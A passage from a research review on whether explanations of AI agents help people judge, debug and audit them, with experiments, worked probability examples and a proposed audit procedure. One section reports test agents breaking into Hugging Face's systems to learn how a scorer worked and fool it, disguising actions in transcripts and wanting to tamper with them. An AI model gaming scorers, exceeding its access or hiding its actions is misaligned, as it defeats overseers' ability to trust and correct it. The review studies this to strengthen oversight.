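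This is good evidence that explanations do not always mislead people about themselves. But the participants' understanding of the AI did not change, and neither did how they solved the task. An explanation can evidently help people decide when to delegate without improving their understanding of the AI, so better delegation does not show that they have understood it.

A disagreement with the AI is a good reason for self-doubt only if the AI is right. The loan officer may have found a gap in her own judgement or a fault in the AI. In debugging, the second possibility is the important one, because a developer who treated every difference between her reasoning and an agent's as her own mistake would miss the faults she was looking for.

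Other studies of delegation have been less encouraging. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes an experiment by Lai and colleagues in which people decided, before a model was deployed, which kinds of case to trust it with. This method did better than the model alone, but explanations did not significantly improve it, and explanations of the model as a whole lowered one measure of precision. The estate agents and finance professionals also saw explanations of the AI as a whole. The results may differ because they were experts judging their own ability, whereas Lai and colleagues' participants had to judge the model.

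### Information that differs between right and wrong answers

To improve resolution, a remedy has to give people information that differs between the cases where they are right and the cases where they are wrong. An AI's accuracy on different kinds of case can provide such information. In the salary experiment, Papantonis and Belle told some participants that the AI was right 91% of the time when it predicted a salary below $100,000, but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. Other participants saw only the AI's confidence in each prediction.

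The clearest difference appeared when participants disagreed with the AI at first, were unsure of their own answer, and saw that the AI was confident. Those who knew its record switched to its answer 89% of the time when it predicted a low salary and 41% of the time when it predicted a high one. For those who did not know its record, the figures were 60% and 57%. People seem to have used the record sensibly, though there were too few cases for reliable statistical tests, and switching measures reliance rather than confidence.

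An explanation can also cite evidence that the reader can check. In the study by Gor and colleagues, 23 experienced quiz players competed in two tournaments alongside 16 AI agents. On some questions, a human team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%.

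Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question led teams to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the team, while another with 80% confidence gave a different answer. The players read both explanations, preferred the second agent's citation because it came from the text of the question, and correctly switched to that agent's answer.

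The paper's main text does not show how the researchers calculated the 12% figure or whether it means percentage points. The agents wrote their own explanations, so those that cited clues may have been better agents or may have been answering easier questions. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause and effect. The figure also covers only half of what matters for resolution, because it leaves out whether citations made teams equally quick to abandon right answers. If they did, citations would make people easier to persuade but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

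Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations, but quotations were not among the best predictors of whether an agent was right. The best predictors included whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. An agent could therefore win a team's trust with a quotation that had little to do with its answer. Citing relevant evidence was the only feature among the top predictors of both right answers and teams' choices.

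Explanations also seem to have played a small part in most decisions. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The most common reason was that the agents agreed with each other (54.8%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35.0%), while explanations accounted for 4.4%.

### What has been tried on agents

The quiz tournaments resemble work with agents more closely than the other experiments do. On some questions, an agent could interrupt and answer for its team without permission, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game, so they had to decide how far to trust an agent that acts on its own.

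Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them all active. Together, the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions to mute came too late. Another 18% came too early, by an average of nearly ten questions in a 20-question game.

Players also got better with practice at picking the right answer when the two agents disagreed. Teams' success rate in these cases rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. This looks like a real gain in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though the topics changed from round to round. Some of the rise may be a recovery from unusually bad early rounds, because the starting rate was well below the 50% that Gor and colleagues would expect from teams that simply deferred to an agent.

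Quiz players get feedback quickly, but an agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps to produce a result, and its user may not discover a mistake for weeks. She is in a similar position to the blackjack dealer, who sees many hands but never analyses how they turned out.

The clearest test of a remedy for agents that carry out longer tasks used the checking interface for Magentic-UI, which left people more confident in their judgements when they missed errors. The experiments on warnings, tutorials and delegation used separate problems with one answer each, so they did not test whether the same remedies would work for someone who has to follow a plan through 50 steps.

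Researchers could test several of these methods with the Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants would guess the goals of some practice agents, learn the true goal after each guess, and then judge new agents, giving their confidence as a percentage. A second group would do the same practice without feedback, which would avoid the problem in He and colleagues' analysis. Some of the new agents would need strange goals, since people who had practised only on sensible agents might learn to expect sensible ones.

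This kind of training is harder to provide for language-model agents, because researchers often don't know why an agent did something. They can more easily check whether it completed its task correctly, so they could train people to judge its results. They would need a separate test to find out whether this also made people better at judging its reasons.

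## What the gap means for debugging and auditing agents

Debuggers use explanations to find the cause of a failure so that they can repair the agent, while auditors use them to decide whether an agent is fit to release. Overconfidence is more dangerous in auditing. A debugger who is wrong about the cause will probably find out when her repair fails, but if an auditor wrongly approves an agent, nobody may find out until it does harm.

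### The argument against approval by reading

The case against approving an agent on the strength of an explanation has three premises:

1. An audit is worth what it catches.
2. A reviewer's sense of having understood the agent determines when she stops searching and what she signs.
3. That sense is only weakly related to whether she is right.

If reviewers overestimate how well they understand an agent from its explanation, they will often stop looking before they find a fault, so an approval based on reading an explanation is weak evidence that the agent is sound.

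The first premise leaves out some benefits of audits, such as that a company expecting one may build its agents more carefully. But people who rely on an audit's verdict mainly want to know whether it separates faulty agents from sound ones. The third premise rests on experiments such as the Ms. Pac-Man survey, where participants' confidence was barely related to whether their answers were right unless they had seen the video.

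The second premise has the least direct support, because none of these experiments followed professional auditors as they decided when to stop testing. The nearest evidence comes from the Magentic-UI experiments, where participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The premise is also false of an auditor who stops only when she has finished a fixed list of tests, regardless of how well she thinks she understands the agent. The reliability of her approval depends on how good those tests are.

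### What an approval is worth

Suppose 20 of every 100 agents a reviewer sees have a serious fault, and she approves 90% of the sound agents and 60% of the faulty ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound agents | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Faulty agents | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Of the 84 agents she approves, 12 are faulty, so her approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 14%. Her rejections are more informative because they raise it from 20% to 50%.

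In general, if a reviewer approves a share s of the sound agents and a share f of the faulty ones, then

odds of a fault after approval = odds before × f / s

The odds are the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying by f / s, which is two thirds in the example, gives odds of about 0.17, or a 14% chance of a fault. To lower that chance to 2% while still approving 90% of the sound agents, the reviewer could approve only about 7% of the faulty ones.

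Even so, the reviewer stopped eight of the 20 faulty agents, which may well justify a few hours of reading. But her manager may take her signature to mean that an agent is almost certainly sound, and cancel other tests. When she sincerely reports that she understands the agent, the manager has no reason to suspect that one in seven approved agents is faulty.

### Checking an agent's rules

The rates in that example are invented, but experiments on formal rules give some idea of real ones. Some researchers describe an agent's behaviour in formal logic, where every symbol has an exact meaning, and claim that this lets people understand the agent. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about one family of these logics. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

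The title stands for signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true over time. G with an interval means a condition must hold throughout the interval, and F means it must hold at least once. A specification, or set of rules, might require an agent to stay two squares away from its opponents throughout the first 30 steps (G) and to reach a flag at some point in those steps (F).

Siu and colleagues showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited how the agent could move. The agent had to bring a flag home while avoiding any opponents, who never moved. Each person judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60, half of which were sound. There were three possible answers: every plan that obeys the specification wins, some plans that obey it lose, or no plan can obey it.

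Participants were right 45% of the time. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored 33%, so they understood something. But someone who approved every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%.

People tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about sound specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed the agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan, although the task required considering every plan the rules allowed. If so, the second premise describes them well, because they stopped searching as soon as the rules seemed to make sense.

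The text of the paper does not give the approval rates, but the overall accuracy limits what they can be. Let s and f be the shares of sound and faulty specifications that people approved, and let w be the share of faulty ones that they rejected for the wrong reason. They then judged a share 1 − f − w of the faulty ones correctly. Since half of the specifications were sound,

½s + ½(1 − f − w) = 0.453, and so f = s + 0.093 − w

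An approval was therefore evidence of soundness only if people rejected more than about 9% of the faulty specifications for the wrong reason. If they approved 70% of the sound ones and rejected 20% of the faulty ones for the wrong reason, they would have approved 59% of the faulty ones. At these rates, approval would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 17% for the 100 agents in the earlier example.

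People who knew more about formal methods, the field that develops such logics, tended to score a little higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who knew the field best were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Thirteen people are too few to show that experts' confidence is uninformative, and the five-point verbal scale cannot measure how overconfident they were. Siu and colleagues also translated the symbols into English. Participants preferred the translation, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

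In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on these results through active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, with only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw three routes for the agent that obeyed the rules and won before they could approve a specification, or one route that obeyed the rules and lost before they could reject it. For one of these groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

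| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the benefit of drawing routes with feedback, calculated from the published averages, runs from −6 to 16 points, so a useful improvement is also possible. No group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

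The routes people drew show that a few examples of good behaviour prove little. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who rightly rejected one. Their examples were correct, but the same rules also allowed the agent to lose. One participant instead looked for failures by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing routes that the rules allow, or having software generate them, but they have not tested either idea.

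In this experiment, people were not significantly more accurate on sound specifications than on faulty ones, so the tendency to approve did not clearly reappear. If they were right 65% of the time about both, they approved 65% of the sound specifications and 35% of the faulty ones. At these rates, about 12% of the approved agents would be faulty, compared with 20% of the original 100, but the reviewers would also reject 28 of the 80 sound agents.

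### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations can be much more useful after something has gone wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee properly. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object the robot was used to.

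Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. Beside each snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw a generated picture of what the robot's surroundings would have had to look like for it to do the right thing. Two neural networks produce this picture. The first, called a world model, predicts how the world will change after an action:

P(next state | current state, action)

The researchers use it to predict what would have followed if the robot had taken the right action. The second network learns from the same experience in reverse order:

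P(previous state | current state, action)

It works back from the predicted outcome to a situation in which the robot would have chosen that action.

Participants picked an object from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers had done | Right with the pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
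| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with the pictures took no longer than the other group and reported higher satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. Ratings and accuracy rose together, so an explanation that people like may also be a good one. But Singh and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of each diagnosis, so we don't know whether participants could tell their right diagnoses from the 35% that were wrong. Participants gave their ratings only once, at the end, so we also don't know whether they noticed how badly they had done in the hardest scenario.

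The task suited this kind of explanation because every fault was a change in the robot's surroundings. The pictures showed the surroundings the robot expected, so people could find the fault by comparing two images. The researchers also made sure that one of the snapshots showed the moment the robot went wrong. A debugger who had to find that moment herself, or whose agent had learned the wrong goal, might benefit much less. She would still have an advantage over an auditor, because she could put a missing object back, run the robot again and see whether her diagnosis was right.

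### Experts, follow-up tests and second opinions

Professional auditors may know more than most of these participants, and may have more time and better tools. More knowledge would probably help, but it does not remove the problem. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 29 researchers who already knew a closely related logic and found that they made errors similar to those of students. The project began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

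Hurley and colleagues' participants spent about twice as long when they had to draw routes, but the extra time did not clearly help. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods are not necessarily practised at checking specifications by hand, and that training in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful. Neither experiment tested people with that training as a separate group.

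Automated checking is a stronger response to this problem. In a small game, a program can check whether any permitted route loses, so the auditor does not have to trust her own reading of the rules. But the program can check only the requirements that somebody has written down. The auditor still has to judge whether those requirements capture what people want from the agent, and the formal rules were supposed to help her make that judgement.

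Another reply is that careful investigators use an explanation to form a hypothesis and then test it. This is a good use of explanations, and the argument does not apply to it, because the approval then rests on the test. The coffee experiment shows how much a good source of hypotheses can help. However, a person who already feels that she understands an agent has little reason to check, and in practice people often skip the test. Researchers did so for most of the heatmap claims that Atrey and colleagues reviewed.

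Several reviewers may also catch faults that one would miss. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of sound agents and 60% of faulty ones, as in the first example, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If a company releases only the agents that every reviewer approves, the chance that a released agent is faulty falls to 10% with two reviewers and about 3% with five. But all five reviewers would approve only 59% of the sound agents.

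If the same things mislead every reviewer, adding reviewers leaves the chance of a fault at 14%. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Levy and colleagues' participants seem to have shared wrong expectations about reasoning texts, so the judgements of people who read the same trace may be far from independent. A company could make reviewers' mistakes less alike by giving them different evidence, such as an explanation for one and only test results for another.

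### Inferring a motive from agents' records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

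The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Much of it supports the conclusion. The agents often wrote openly about fooling the scorer. They had also already found a way to produce the answers, so they had little to gain by stealing them, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. This belief was false, and the investigators could hardly have discovered it without reading what the agents wrote. Many agents gave the same reason, but this agreement counts for less because they had been reading one another's messages.

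The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had disguised some of their actions in at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%). The investigators found only small tests of this kind, but they could not rule out larger, better-hidden cases. This is less of a problem for judging the agents' motives, because the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents because they did not have time to read so much text themselves. The main agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they did not notice it lying but were "not confident we would have detected it". The AI readers also showed the weakness that human readers show with fluent traces. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous"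 and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Some results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. Their main estimate was that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

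The investigators could not query the main model, which limited their ability to test the agents' motive. With access, they could have told the agents in a sealed simulation that the scorer would look only at the answer, then checked whether the agents still tried to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators and OpenAI had also agreed to leave out some questions, such as whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants full investigations to cover that question and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

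Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is well supported but still a hypothesis, so OpenAI could not safely conclude from it that correcting the agents' false belief about the scorer would have prevented the attack.

### The agent's own verdict

When there is too much for people to read, a company may be tempted to ask an agent whether its own work is sound. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 programming tasks to coding agents built on three language models. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, they told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating.

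| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the published overconfidence scores. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but a gap of at least 20 points remained for every model.

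The ordinary estimates were also very poor at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each, the agents would have rated the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when chance alone would give 50%. Gemini's estimates had a Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better. Giving the overall success rate of 22% as the estimate every time would have scored 0.17.

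For GPT, looking for bugs lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong, so, as with Reviewer A, it did not improve resolution. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further when the solution was wrong, as a company would want, but these differences could be due to chance.

Asking several models does not solve the problem either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they all agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

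The agents in this study could read the code but not run it, and agents that can run tests should judge their work better. Newer models may also be better calibrated. But the agents in this study had no apparent reason to hide their failures, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to make a scorer believe they had succeeded. A company should give even less weight to an agent's judgement of its own work when the agent might be trying to do the same.

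### A procedure for auditing agents

An audit can account for this by giving weight to a reviewer's understanding only after she has demonstrated it. Some evidence supports each of the steps proposed below, but none of these studies has tested them together.

The reviewer should read the explanation, write down what she expects the agent to do in a set of new situations, and only then run the agent. Different accounts of the agent should lead to different predictions in these situations, such as one where the villager is moved to the near side of the bridge. There is reasonable evidence that making predictions and checking them makes people notice gaps in their understanding. Chromik and colleagues' online participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding by a full point after seeing their results on test questions. Whether the method leads auditors to find more faults is unknown.

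The auditor should give each prediction and her final verdict as a probability, so that the company can compare her confidence with her accuracy. The experiments in this section do not show that stating probabilities improves judgement.

Someone other than the reviewer should prepare some agents with known faults and some without, and mix them in with the agents under review without telling the reviewer which are which. Without the sound agents, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Siu, Hurley and Singh and their colleagues all used known faults to measure how well people did, so the method works as a measurement. They did not test it as a routine part of a company's audits, where planted faults might be easier to find than real ones.

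This step needs more agents than a company might expect. If a reviewer catches eight of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In the first example, she could approve at most about 7% of faulty agents to bring the chance of a fault down to 2%. She would have to catch 40 out of 40 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that she meets this standard.

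The company should then score its reviewers and show them the results. It can replace the invented 90% and 60% in the formula with the shares of sound and faulty agents that a reviewer approves, and so calculate how much evidence her approval provides. It can also compare the probabilities she gave with her results to see whether rechecking the verdicts she was least sure of would catch her mistakes. The evidence that feedback also improves people's judgement is mixed and comes mostly from simpler tasks.

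Finally, the reviewer should test the explanation by intervening. If it implies that the agent aims at tunnels, she moves the tunnel. If a trace gives the lowest fare as the reason for choosing a train, she changes the fares and checks whether the agent's choice changes. Of the five steps, this one has the best evidence that it exposes false explanations, because Atrey and colleagues used it to discover that the popular reading of the Breakout heatmap was wrong. It requires a working copy of the agent and a safe place to run it, so a reviewer who has only the records cannot do it.
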